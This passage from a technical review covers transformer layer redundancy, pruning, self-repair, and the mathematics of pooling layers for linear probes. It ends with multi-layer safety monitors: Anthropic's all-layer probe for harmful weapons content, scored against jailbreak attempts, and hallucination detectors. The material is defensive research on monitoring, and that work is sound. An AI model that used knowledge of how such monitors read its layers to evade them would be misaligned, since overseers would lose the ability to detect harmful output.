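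Early exit became practical when developers trained models for it. *LayerSkip* (2024) drops random layers during training, later ones more often, and rewards correct predictions from every depth through one shared output step. When generating text, the model drafts tokens from an early layer and then runs the remaining layers to check and correct them. This made summarisation up to 2.16 times faster and coding 1.82 times faster. The speedup is good evidence that early predictions often match the final ones, but the method still runs the later layers on every draft, so it doesn't show that they are dispensable.

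### Attention layers and MLP layers

Each transformer layer contains an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer, which He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed separately in *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*. LLaMA-3-70B ran 43.4 per cent faster without half of its attention sublayers and lost only 1.8 per cent of its performance. Dropping MLP sublayers made performance collapse, because the model became much worse at telling tokens apart. *ElastiFormer* (2024) found a milder contrast in Gemma-2-2b, where skipping MLP sublayers reduced performance faster than removing attention heads.

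He and colleagues attribute the redundancy to sparse attention patterns, token vectors that have become too similar to one another, and small attention outputs. They found the same redundancy in models with random weights. Untrained models have no skills to lose, so redundancy in them can only mean that attention barely changes the states. Part of the effect therefore comes from the architecture rather than from learned duplication between layers.

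For a readout that combines layers, the result suggests that many attention updates are small, though they may still be informative. For example, a head that copies one name from earlier in the text adds little to the residual stream and matters only for the occasional token.

### From similar to removable

A layer can be essential even if it barely changes the direction of the residual stream state, so block influence and similar metrics can fail completely as measures of importance. Hinostroza and colleagues proved this by constructing, for any labelled dataset with distinct inputs, a transformer that classifies every example correctly but gets every example wrong after removing the layer rated least important by cosine similarity.

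The simplest version of the construction needs three layers and three coordinates. The model answers A if the first coordinate ends up larger than the second, and B if it ends up smaller. This comparison doesn't use the third coordinate. The correct answer is A.

| Layer | What it does | State afterwards | Cosine with previous state | Answer without this layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | | (0, 1, 0) | | |
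| 1 | Adds 100 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 100) | 0.01 | A |
| 2 | Adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 100) | 0.99995 | B |
| 3 | Adds 100 times the first coordinate to itself, and clears the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.01 | Tie |

Layer 2 makes a tiny change that layer 3 then amplifies. Layer 1 turns the state by almost 90 degrees, but removing it doesn't change the answer because nothing downstream uses the third coordinate. The cosine is therefore a misleading measure of how much either layer matters. Massive activations in real models follow roughly the same pattern, in which a large coordinate appears early, hides other changes and vanishes near the end.

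A proof that such networks exist doesn't show how common the problem is, so Hinostroza and colleagues removed single layers from three trained models and measured accuracy on ten datasets. The correlation between a layer's cosine score and the resulting change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A negative correlation is expected, since removing layers that change the state more should lower accuracy more, but the score accounts for only 21, 5 and 2 per cent of the variation (the squared correlations). These figures exclude the first and last two layers, which are obvious outliers.

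In the starkest case, removing layer 16 of OLMo cut accuracy by 66 per cent on average, even though the layer's cosine score marks it as unimportant. The paper also reports that cosine similarity misjudged a layer's rank in 93.8 per cent of cases, but this figure is less useful because even a decent measure could often miss the exact rank among 28 layers. Random guessing would miss it 96.4 per cent of the time.

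Similarity predicted damage much better in the study of 3D vision models by Zhang and colleagues. Across all the runs of layers they deleted from one model, cosine similarity and damage had a correlation above 0.9. But the runs varied in length. A longer run changes the states more, and deleting it does more harm, which would by itself produce a strong correlation. Hinostroza and colleagues compared single layers, so run length couldn't affect their correlation. Most of the removable layers in the vision models were early in the stack, whereas in most language models they are in the middle or late part.

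Cosine similarity remains attractive because it is fast. Using it to choose which quarter of LLaMA-3-8B's layers to remove took about 9 minutes on average, against 4.6 hours for removing layers one by one and checking accuracy. The slower method gave better models: when Hinostroza and colleagues chose layers separately for each of eight tests, the average score was 67.5 with the accuracy method and 59.5 with cosine similarity, compared with 70.0 for the full model.

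### Replacement against interchange

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) tested whether different measures of layer equivalence agree. It measured the KL divergence from the original model after either copying one layer's weights over another's (replacement) or exchanging the two layers' positions (interchange). For replacement, it used the worse of the two directions. It then used each measure to choose layers to delete and recorded the rise in perplexity on a 5,000-word sample of Wikipedia text.

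| How the layers were chosen | Qwen3-8B, one layer | Qwen3-8B, three layers | Llama-3.1-8B, one layer | Llama-3.1-8B, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 2.5% | 10.2% | 9.2% | 40.3% |
| Block influence | 2.5% | 20.3% | 24.1% | 489.5% |
| Random | 6.6% | 17.2% | 20.2% | 40.4% |
| CKA | 9.6% | 24.3% | not given | not given |
| Replacement | 11.2% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 39.1% |

In Qwen3-8B, removing the layers selected by CKA or replacement did more damage than removing random layers. Interchange worked well, and when only one layer was removed, block influence selected the same one, layer 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, interchange and replacement tied, but neither beat random selection when three layers were removed. Each random figure comes from one draw, so small differences from it mean little. The three-layer interchange figure for Qwen3-8B is from the better of two variants; the other,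 which spread the deletions out, degraded performance by 15.3 per cent.

The failure of block influence in Llama-3.1-8B is odd. The metric ranked layers 2, 3 and 5 as the most removable, although Men and colleagues had found that the most removable layers in Llama 2 were in the middle and later part of the model. Details such as how the first token is counted in the average could be responsible.

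Garcia argues that interchange finds removable layers because two layers that commute make nearly independent contributions, but an independent contribution can still be large. In Llama-3.1-8B, interchange changed the output less than replacement did for every neighbouring pair, yet deletions based on interchange did no less damage than those based on replacement. His advice to run both tests on a model before removing or merging its layers is better supported than his argument for preferring one test.

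### Removable for which task?

Which layers can be removed also depends on what the shortened model is meant to do. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026), Kim, Yun and colleagues pruned seven or nine layers from three 8-billion-parameter models, using seven search methods and two goals. When the goal was low perplexity on web text, the searches mostly removed a continuous run of middle-to-late layers. When the goal was a clear margin between right and wrong answers to common-sense questions, they removed layers scattered through the model.

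The two kinds of pruned model had very different perplexities but similar question-answering scores. When the simplest search removed nine layers from Qwen3-8B, the model pruned for perplexity had an average perplexity of 32 on three text collections, against 16 for the full model. The model pruned for answer margins had a perplexity of about 54,000, which means that it had lost the ability to model ordinary text. On six question-answering tests, the first averaged 54.7 per cent and the second 53.3, against 74.1 for the full model. Kim and colleagues changed the goal and the data together, so their experiment can't separate their effects, and they ran each setting only once.

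Hinostroza and colleagues saw the same dependence for single layers. Removing block 14 of OLMo cut accuracy by about 41 per cent on mathematics instructions and about 1 per cent on programming instructions. Some of the variation between datasets is presumably noise, because accuracy on a limited set of questions fluctuates more than a cosine averaged over many tokens.

Multiple-choice tests are especially forgiving because the model only has to score the right option above a few others, which it can do even when its probabilities are badly damaged. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) isolates questions that a model could answer before pruning both by writing the answer and by choosing it from a list. After pruning, the model often failed to write the answer but still chose it correctly, so it retained the knowledge in some form.

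Removing layers harms mathematics and programming much more. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing just one layer can sharply reduce scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test, and that the critical layers differ between Qwen and Mistral. Summaries were largely stable in the same experiment, so they probably collapsed in Llama2-7B only because many layers were removed at once. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing a single layer from Qwen3-8B, such as 6, 23 or 35, sharply reduced accuracy on GSM8K, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. Layer 6 also stood out in Garcia's tests, where deleting it raised perplexity by 73.9 per cent.

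Length could explain some of this. If a damaged model makes an unrecoverable error on 1 per cent of tokens, only 13 per cent of its 200-token solutions will be correct. Gromov and colleagues tested this by having a pruned Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. MMLU accuracy stayed flat over a wide range of pruning, as it had without written reasoning, while scores on GSM8K and the common-sense test HellaSwag fell as soon as any layers were removed. They conclude that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for producing long output. The comparison is a little weak, because written reasoning had already lowered the full model's MMLU score from about 69 to 43 per cent.

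The choice of layers matters here too. When Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the analysis on LLaMA-3-8B and chose layers by their effect on accuracy, HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75 per cent with 22 per cent of the layers removed, and removing two layers barely reduced GSM8K accuracy. So some layers can be removed without much harm to reasoning, but a similarity score is a poor way to identify them.

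### Self-repair

A layer may contribute a lot even when removing it barely changes the output. Suppose a layer normally adds 2 to the logit of the correct answer. If it is removed, the input to later layers changes, and they raise that logit by 1.6 more than before. The logit falls by only 0.4, a fifth of the layer's contribution.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. This happened even though the models were trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so they had not been trained with components missing. The paper also found late MLP layers that lower the probability of the most likely token. These layers offer a second route to repair, because they can lower it less when an ablation weakens the prediction.

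Both routes appear in a well-studied circuit of GPT-2 small that completes sentences with the right person's name. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recounts that when researchers ablate the attention heads that copy the name, backup heads start copying it, and heads that normally suppress the name weaken. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measures repair against a baseline in which the rest of the network doesn't respond. As the researchers removed more heads, the backups contributed more and the suppression faded, and by the tenth head the suppression had almost disappeared. When they cut only the direct connection from the removed heads to selected later heads, the suppressing heads still weakened but the backups did not compensate, so the backups seem to respond to wider changes in the computation.

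Normalisation can also produce repair. Removing a write usually makes the stream shorter, so the next normalisation scales everything else up. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* cites earlier work by Rushing and Nanda that attributes part of self-repair to this effect. But normalisation doesn't explain all self-repair. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) held the normalisation of GPT-2 small at its original values while removing the name-copying heads, its method for finding the backup heads worked slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 instead of 0.94.

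Self-repair may help explain why removing several layers together does more damage than the sum of removing each one alone. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 separately raised perplexity by 5.1, 6.5 and 5.4 per cent, a total of 17.0. Deleting all three together raised it by 22.3 per cent. He attributes the excess to disturbances that accumulate from layer to layer, but it would also occur if some of these layers compensate for the others when those are deleted alone. Hinostroza and colleagues likewise found that removing one layer can make another more or less important.

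Researchers still disagree about how much of this is purposeful repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats a deletion as a dose whose size depends on the value that replaces the component's output, such as zero or its average. Some doses push the model into states that normal inputs don't produce. The paper also cites Oskin's finding that, across 18 models, the contributions opposing the predicted token are typically seven times as large as those supporting it. With so much opposition always present, removing one component can shift the balance in ways that look like repair, even if no part of the network serves as a backup.

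## When averaging layers keeps a signal and when it loses it

Whether a probe can use an average of many layers depends mainly on how many of the layers contain the signal and how much of their noise they share. Experiments that skip layers don't settle this question.

### A signal in some of the layers

To illustrate with a model far simpler than a real network, suppose a probe reads each of $L$ layers along one fixed direction. In $k$ of the layers, the reading is higher by $a$ when the input has some property, such as being a harmful request. In the other layers, the property makes no difference. Each reading also includes noise unrelated to the property, with variance 1 at each layer and correlation $r$ between any two layers. In a residual stream, $r$ is likely to be high, because each layer's state contains most of the previous one.

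A single layer with the signal has a signal-to-noise ratio of $a$. For the mean of all $L$ layers,

$$\text{signal} = \frac{ka}{L}, \qquad \text{noise variance} = \frac{L + L(L-1)r}{L^2} = \frac{1+(L-1)r}{L}.$$

The numerator is the sum of $L$ variances of 1 and $L(L-1)$ covariances of $r$. Dividing the signal by the square root of the noise variance gives the mean's signal-to-noise ratio. The table shows this ratio for 32 layers, next to two other readouts.

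| Layers with the signal | Noise correlation | Mean of all layers | Best non-negative layer weights | Best weights of either sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.95 | 1.03a | 1.03a | 1.03a |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.13a | 1.02a | 8.4a |
| 32 | 0 | 5.7a | 5.7a | 5.7a |
| 4 | 0 | 0.71a | 2a | 2a |

Averaging 32 layers makes a signal present in all of them 5.7 times as clear if the noise in each layer is independent. If the layers are highly redundant, with a noise correlation of 0.95, the gain is only 2.5 per cent because they share most of their noise. At that correlation, averaging shrinks a signal present in only four layers to an eighth of its size but barely reduces the noise, so the signal is only 13 per cent as clear in the mean as in a single layer that contains it.

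For a probe with $a = 2$ and normally distributed noise, one good layer gives an AUROC of 0.92. If the noise correlation is 0.95, averaging all 32 layers raises this to 0.93 for the persistent signal and lowers it to 0.57 for the brief one, which is little better than guessing.

If $k$ of $L$ layers carry the signal and the noise in any two layers has correlation $r$, the mean beats a single layer that carries it only if $k > \sqrt{L(1+(L-1)r)}$. With 32 layers, at least 6 must carry the signal when $r = 0$, 23 when $r = 0.5$, and all 32 when $r = 0.95$.

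### Subtracting the noise that layers share

Concatenation does better on brief signals because a probe can give some layers negative weights. With $r = 0.95$, each layer's noise has a part common to all layers, with variance 0.95, and a private part with variance 0.05. Subtracting a layer without the signal from a layer with it cancels the common part and keeps the signal. The private parts leave a variance of 0.1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is already 3.2a.

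With four signal layers, the best linear weights come very close to taking the mean of those four and subtracting the mean of the other 28. The remaining noise variance is $0.05 \times (1/4 + 1/28) = 0.0143$, which gives 8.4a. The exact formula for the best linear weights is

$$\text{SNR}_{\text{best}} = a\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-r}\left(k - \frac{r k^2}{1+(L-1)r}\right)}.$$

If all 32 layers contain the signal, no layer contains only noise. The best weights for combining the layers are then equal, so concatenating them works no better than averaging them.

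Score averaging avoids the dilution because a perfectly trained probe gives no weight to a layer without the signal. Averaging the probes' logits therefore gives 1.02a, the same as the mean of the four useful layers. But score averaging can't subtract the shared noise, because each probe uses only its own layer.

The best weights are those of Fisher's linear discriminant, which multiplies the difference between the two classes' averages by the inverse of the noise covariance. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* shows how much the choice of weights can matter even within a single layer. Projecting the state onto the difference between true and false answers gave an AUROC of 0.834, while a version of Fisher's discriminant with a stabilised covariance estimate reached 0.920 and a strongly regularised logistic regression reached 0.952.

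Neuroscientists compare the same two readouts, a plain sum and a weighted sum, when they combine recordings from many neurons. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* explains that adding up more neurons steadily improves detection when their noise is uncorrelated, but correlated noise limits the gain. Adibi, McDonald and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex*, using neurons that respond to whisker vibrations. On average, one fixed set of Fisher weights discriminated between vibration strengths 55 per cent better than a plain sum. Shared noise made the plain sum less accurate but hardly affected the weighted readout.

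In the illustrative model, shared noise improves the weighted readout, raising the ratio from 2a to 8.4a. Adibi and colleagues saw such a benefit in only some groups of neurons, and it disappeared after the rats had adapted to a vibration. The figure of 8.4a is therefore a favourable case, which assumes that the shared noise is equally strong in every layer and that its correlation stays the same after training. If the correlation fell to 0.5 on new inputs, the same weights would give 2.6a.

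### The price of concatenation

For a 32-layer model with a residual stream 4,096 wide, a linear probe on the mean of the layers has 4,096 weights, while a probe on their concatenation has 131,072. Even a probe on a single layer can have too many weights for a small dataset. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) points out that a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is a signal. It therefore scores the probe only on held-out examples, chooses the regularisation in a separate inner round of cross-validation, and repeats the procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels.

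A rough calculation shows how extra inputs hurt. Suppose a probe uses the difference between the two classes' averages as its weights, and each of its $p$ inputs has independent noise of variance 1. With $N$ training examples, half in each class, the error in each weight has variance $4/N$, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls from $a$ to about

$$\frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2 + 4p/N}}.$$

With $a = 2$ and 1,000 examples, it is 0.89 for 4,096 inputs. If the other 31 layers add only noise, it drops to 0.17 for the full concatenation. This estimate is pessimistic, because real layers share noise and because regularisation reduces the loss. But the loss can still be large. In the hallucination study, a probe on three concatenated layers (early, middle and late) scored 0.870, while a probe on the middle layer alone scored 0.941. The concatenation should contain at least as much information as the middle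 layer, so it probably scored lower because it is harder to fit.

Subtracting shared noise also requires a good estimate of its correlations. According to *Relating the Structure of Noise Correlations in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, estimating these correlations fairly may take ten times as many trials for several thousand neurons as for fewer than 100. A concatenated residual stream has far more than several thousand coordinates.

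Researchers often shrink the input with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applies it to 24,576 numbers from three layers of a model that runs its layers four times. But PCA on a concatenation can discard the differences between layers that make concatenation useful. In the illustrative model, the noise has a variance of about 30 along the component shared by all 32 layers, and 0.05 along any contrast between layers. A real stream has thousands of coordinates, so PCA could use all its components for shared variation and drop a brief signal.

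In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply PCA to each layer separately, usually keeping 50 components, and then concatenate the results. They start from the best layer and add another only if it improves performance. Concatenation keeps the layers distinct, though PCA can still remove a weak signal within a layer.

### Learned layer weights in ELMo and BERT

A compromise that adds few parameters is to learn one weight per layer, as ELMo did for its word vectors in 2018. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) used this method to study BERT, an early transformer. The probe could then use every layer, and the learned weights served as estimates of each layer's contribution to a task.

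In the illustrative model, such weights concentrate on the four useful layers, so they don't dilute a brief signal. They still reach only 1.02a because softmax weights can't be negative.

Like the weights of a concatenated probe, these weights are an unreliable guide to where a signal is. A layer with large values needs only a small weight to contribute as much as a layer with small values and a large weight. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) adds that the weights come from training data alone, so they don't show which layers matter on unseen data. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* supplements the weights with a test on held-out data that adds layers one at a time and records how much the score rises.

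*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) compared a weighted sum of 13 states with their concatenation on grammatical tasks. Concatenation did slightly better, but its input was 13 times as large. Single upper layers did about as well as the weighted sum. This pattern would appear if many layers carried the signal and shared much of their noise, though the comparison doesn't measure the noise.

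### When the direction turns with depth

In the model, the signal has the same direction at every layer. If a property instead adds (1, 0) to the state at one layer and (0, 1) at the next, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71 instead of 1. Using a separate direction for each layer would preserve the full signal.

Concept directions in real models rotate from layer to layer. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) computed a direction for each mathematical concept by taking the average state over texts about that concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. The cosine between a concept's directions at adjacent layers was 0.88 to 0.90. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found that directions that change a model's willingness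 to take risks rotate faster. In four models, the cosine was about 0.5 for layers two apart and near chance for layers eight apart, with one exception that remained fairly stable.

If the cosine shrinks by the same factor with every layer, the cost of averaging is easy to calculate.

| Cosine between adjacent layers | Signal left after averaging 5 layers | Signal left after averaging 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
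| 0.90, close to Gangloff's figure | 92% | 65% |
| 0.71, close to the figure from Kocielnik and colleagues | 79% | 41% |

Averaging a few neighbouring layers is therefore much safer than averaging all the layers. Kocielnik and colleagues saw a similar loss when they compared different steering directions. Averaging each direction over the layers before comparing them, instead of comparing them within each layer, changed the measured similarity about eightfold.

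Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, tracked 17 concepts in 29 models and divided each model's layers into regions around the peaks in how well a concept separates. The mean cosine between a concept's direction at the start and end of a region was 0.285, whereas estimation error alone would have lowered it only to about 0.970. Both Henry and Kocielnik et al. use absolute cosines, so a complete reversal of direction, the worst case for averaging, would look like perfect stability.

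However, a low cosine doesn't prove that the earlier signal is gone. If the property adds (1, 0) at one layer and (1, 1) at the next, the cosine is 0.71, but the first coordinate is 1 at both layers and stays 1 when they are averaged. Applying a probe trained at one layer to another, without retraining, tests directly whether the earlier signal is still there.

Some of the turning may be correctable. Gangloff found that directions computed from random mixtures of texts drifted as fast as concept directions, so the drift seems to be a general property of the stream rather than of particular concepts. A single linear map, fitted on three quarters of the concepts, predicted the other concepts' directions four layers away with a cosine of 0.79 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 without the map. Applying such maps before averaging could preserve some of the signal. These figures may be too optimistic,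 though, because the directions at every layer came from the same texts and so shared sampling errors.

### When updates cancel

Suppose layer 5 adds 2 to a coordinate and layer 6 subtracts 2. The two updates sum to zero, so averaging updates removes the signal. Averaging states keeps some of it, because the state after layer 5 still contains the 2, which contributes about 0.06 to a mean of 32 states.

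*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found that neighbouring layers make opposing updates in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. Over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine between neighbouring updates averaged about −0.2 and was as low as −0.4 for some pairs of layers. Updates farther apart were mostly perpendicular or positively related. When the researchers doubled one layer's update, the next layer's update opposed it more strongly, which is evidence that the next layer responds to it.

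A cosine of −0.2 makes the sum of two equally long updates only 11 per cent shorter than if they were perpendicular. But cancellation is much stronger than average in particular directions. Patrawala and colleagues approximated how a layer responds to small changes in its input. Many of the directions that contributed most to the previous layer's update had a response near −1, which means the layer would remove what the previous layer added there. Others had a response near +0.5, which means the layer would strengthen the addition. A signal could therefore disappear from an average of updates even when most of the updates' total length remains.

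CKA ignores such reversals, so the high CKA between updates that Gahtan and colleagues measured is compatible with cancellation.

### When late layers dominate

An unnormalised mean gives most influence to the layers with the largest values. Suppose an early layer has a signal of 1 and noise with standard deviation 1, while a late layer has no signal and independent noise with standard deviation 8. Their mean has a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.12. Dividing the late layer by 8 before averaging would raise the ratio to 0.71.

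In GPT-2 XL, where the stream grows about eightfold, the last 12 of the 48 layers would account for 47 per cent of the total length of the states, and the first 12 for 10 per cent. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) offers a reason for this growth. The stream gets longer even if all writes are the same length, and a later layer must write a vector about as long as the stream to overwrite its contents. Training therefore favours larger writes in later layers, which lengthen the stream further.

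*Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes to detect deception and divides each layer's state by that layer's root-mean-square length over 512 training examples. The same scaling would work before averaging. Lawson and colleagues standardised each layer's vectors to zero mean and unit variance before training their shared dictionary.

A fixed scale per layer balances the layers only on average, because the length of the residual stream vector also varies between tokens, as *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes. Including the first token when setting the scale could make every other token's state tiny, because the first token has massive activations. Full whitening, which rescales the data to equal variance in every direction, can amplify noise. In the hallucination study, whitening a layer before training the probe lowered AUROC from 0.952 to 0.790.

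### What later layers can add

Alain and Bengio base their account of probes on the data processing inequality. A layer computes its output from the states below it, so it can't add information about the input. If $X$ is the text and $H_l$ the states at all positions after layer $l$, then

$$I(X; H_{l+1}) \le I(X; H_l),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Yet linear probes often do better at later layers. In an image network with 16 blocks, Alain and Bengio saw the error of their probes fall from 94 per cent after the first block to 31 per cent after the last.

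For example, let $x$ and $y$ each be +1 or −1, and let the label be their product. The state $(x, y, 0)$ determines the label, but if all four combinations of $x$ and $y$ are equally common, every linear probe on it has an AUROC of 0.5. If the next layer writes the product into the third coordinate, the state becomes $(x, y, xy)$ and a linear probe can classify every case correctly. If a later layer erases the product, the state returns to $(x, y, 0)$ and the AUROC of every linear probe is again 0.5.

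Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that captures this difference. For a restricted family of predictors, such as linear probes, the usable information that a state has about a label is how much the family's lowest achievable average prediction error, in bits, falls when the predictors can see the state. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation.

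The inequality covers all positions together, so a single position can still gain information from earlier tokens through attention. In Gangloff's texts, the embedding of the last token alone couldn't separate concepts (AUROC 0.49 to 0.50), but the state at the same position reached 0.65 to 0.67 after one layer.

The mean of several states can't contain more information than the states themselves, and the full set of states can't contain more than the text. Combining layers can therefore help only by making information easier to read or by including positions and depths that a single state leaves out.

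### Conditions for valid pooling

Averaging is safe for a given signal when several conditions hold together, and each has a fairly cheap test.

| Condition | Check |
|---|---|
| Enough of the averaged layers contain the signal | Train a probe on each layer, score it on held-out examples and compare the number of useful layers with $\sqrt{L(1+(L-1)r)}$ |
| The layers' noise is partly independent | Measure the correlation between layers' readings separately within each class |
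| The signal keeps its direction and sign | Apply each layer's probe to the other layers without retraining or reversing it |
| Opposing writes don't remove the signal | Compare the class difference in each update with the class difference in their sum |
| No layer dominates through its scale | Compare the spread of readings across layers, then rescale and repeat the test |
| The average leaves out little that a linear probe could use | Add a single layer's state to the average and see whether held-out predictions improve |

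If the noise is almost identical across layers, averaging a persistent signal does no harm, but it does little beyond saving storage. The other conditions matter more, because if any of them fails, the average can be worse than one well-chosen layer.

The last check is a form of conditional probing, which *Conditional probing* (2021) introduced. One probe receives the average and a layer's state side by side, and the other receives the average and a block of zeros the same size as that state. If the first probe predicts better on held-out examples, the layer has usable information that the average lacks. A tie is weaker evidence that the layer adds nothing, because with few training examples the first probe may overfit the extra input enough to hide a real gain.

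## Probes that read many layers at once

Several research groups have built detectors that combine layers, and at least one already screens real traffic. When a multi-layer detector beats a single-layer probe, it may do so for three possible reasons. It may have more capacity, so it can fit more complicated rules. It may average out noise that differs between layers. Or it may use information from other layers that the best single layer lacks.

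### A linear probe on every layer

Anthropic's probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* concatenates the states of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 and gives a score at every token. The researchers trained it to recognise exchanges that give harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score the text while the model is still writing it. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's logit over 16 tokens and gave most weight in training to the places where its score for harm was highest. Otherwise the probe would learn to give high scores to harmless openings just because some exchanges that begin that way later turn harmful.

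Reading every layer adds little computation because the model has already produced the states. The paper estimates that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. In the production system of January 2026, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a classifier that uses more compute. The final score weights the probe slightly more than the classifier (0.55 against 0.45).

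To test how many layers the probe needs, the researchers used about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past the model's safeguards. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1 per cent of ordinary conversations. About 1.4 per cent of the attempts succeeded when the probe read all layers, and consistently more succeeded when it read fewer.

This is good evidence that the extra layers helped, but it doesn't show why. Removing layers also removes weights, and the paper reports no comparison between probes with equal numbers of weights. The probe stays linear however many layers it reads, which limits what the extra weights can add. The researchers used about a quarter of their examples and found that using more didn't improve the probe, so they probably had enough data to fit the added weights without much overfitting.

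### Averaging within a band

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* compares ways of combining layers on a different task, telling true answers from false ones. Its main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets, and every probe reads the last token of a supplied answer. The best layer was between 12 and 14 in Llama, between 14 and 16 in Mistral, and 18 in Qwen. Nearby layers did almost as well. For example, layers 17 to 21 in Qwen all scored above 0.93 on TruthfulQA.

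The paper's method, LayerMix, uses this band. It cross-validates a regularised linear probe on each layer, keeps the five layers with the best scores, trains a new probe on each and averages the predicted probabilities. The table gives AUROC averaged over the three models.

| Readout | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-Dialogue | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
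| Average over all layers | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Best single layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| LayerMix | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |

Averaging within the band beat the best single layer in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.0004 to 0.0086, and the difference was statistically significant in six. The more practical benefit is that LayerMix picks its layers from the training data, so nobody has to know the best layer in advance.

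On TruthfulQA, averaging over all layers did worse than using only the middle layer, but on FaithDial it did slightly better than LayerMix. So the effect of including layers outside the band depends heavily on the dataset, even for the same three models.

The number of layers in the average hardly mattered. The mean AUROC was 0.952 with one layer, 0.952 with three, 0.954 with five, 0.953 with seven and 0.952 with ten. Choosing five layers for diversity instead of accuracy lowered it to 0.944.

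The formula for averaging noisy layers gives a rough estimate of how much noise these layers share. Suppose the noise is normally distributed and all five layers carry the signal equally well. If their noise were independent, averaging would have raised AUROC from 0.952 to 0.9999. The actual rise to 0.954 corresponds to a noise correlation of about 0.97. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because the other four layers are a little weaker than the best one, which also limits the gain.

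This study controlled for probe capacity by replacing the linear probe on the best layer with a small neural network of 256 units. AUROC changed by at most 0.002 in any of the nine combinations, so a more flexible probe gained almost nothing from that layer. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.500, which indicates that the high scores don't come from the probes' ability to fit arbitrary labels.

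An AUROC gain of 0.002 is hard to compare with Anthropic's result because the two use different measures. If a probe has a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, with normal noise, a threshold that flags 0.1 per cent of harmless inputs misses 2.8 per cent of harmful ones. Raising the ratio to 5.5 cuts the misses to 0.8 per cent but raises AUROC only from 0.9998 to 0.99995. A monitor that must rarely raise false alarms can therefore benefit from an improvement that barely raises AUROC.

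The band may also be specific to this set-up, in which the model reads answers that somebody else wrote. In a small pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers took the direction that separates true from false supplied answers and applied it to answers the model had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, about the same as guessing.

### Attention over layers

LayerMix weights its five layers the same way for every input. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights depend on the input. Its probe, CLAP, takes the states of all layers at the last token of an answer and shrinks each one to 128 numbers. It then passes the layers as a sequence through a small transformer. An extra learned vector at the start of the sequence gathers information from the layers, and a linear classifier reads the result.

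On the most probable answers from five models, CLAP's average AUROC was 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points higher than that of a linear probe on the last layer. The last layer is a weak baseline, because a probe on another layer can score much higher. In the hallucination study, the last layer scored 0.918 and the best layer 0.952.

Suresh and colleagues used stronger baselines when they trained on one kind of question and tested on another, averaging the results over twenty such pairs. Compared with the layer that did best on validation data, CLAP's AUROC was between 1.6 per cent lower and 3.6 per cent higher, depending on the model. CLAP beat a majority vote over all layers by 1.3 to 5.9 per cent. But a majority vote is a crude average, because it counts a barely positive score as much as a very confident one.

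*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* compares CLAP with averaging more directly. The paper ran CLAP's official code on its own stored states, and CLAP scored 0.928. LayerMix beat CLAP in all nine combinations. Even the plain average over all layers scored 0.944 and beat CLAP on every dataset.

CLAP may have had too little data. It trailed LayerMix by 0.046 on TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), 0.022 on FaithDial (5,848) and 0.009 on HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000). CLAP was also at a slight disadvantage because it trained on two thirds of the data each time, while the other methods trained on four fifths.

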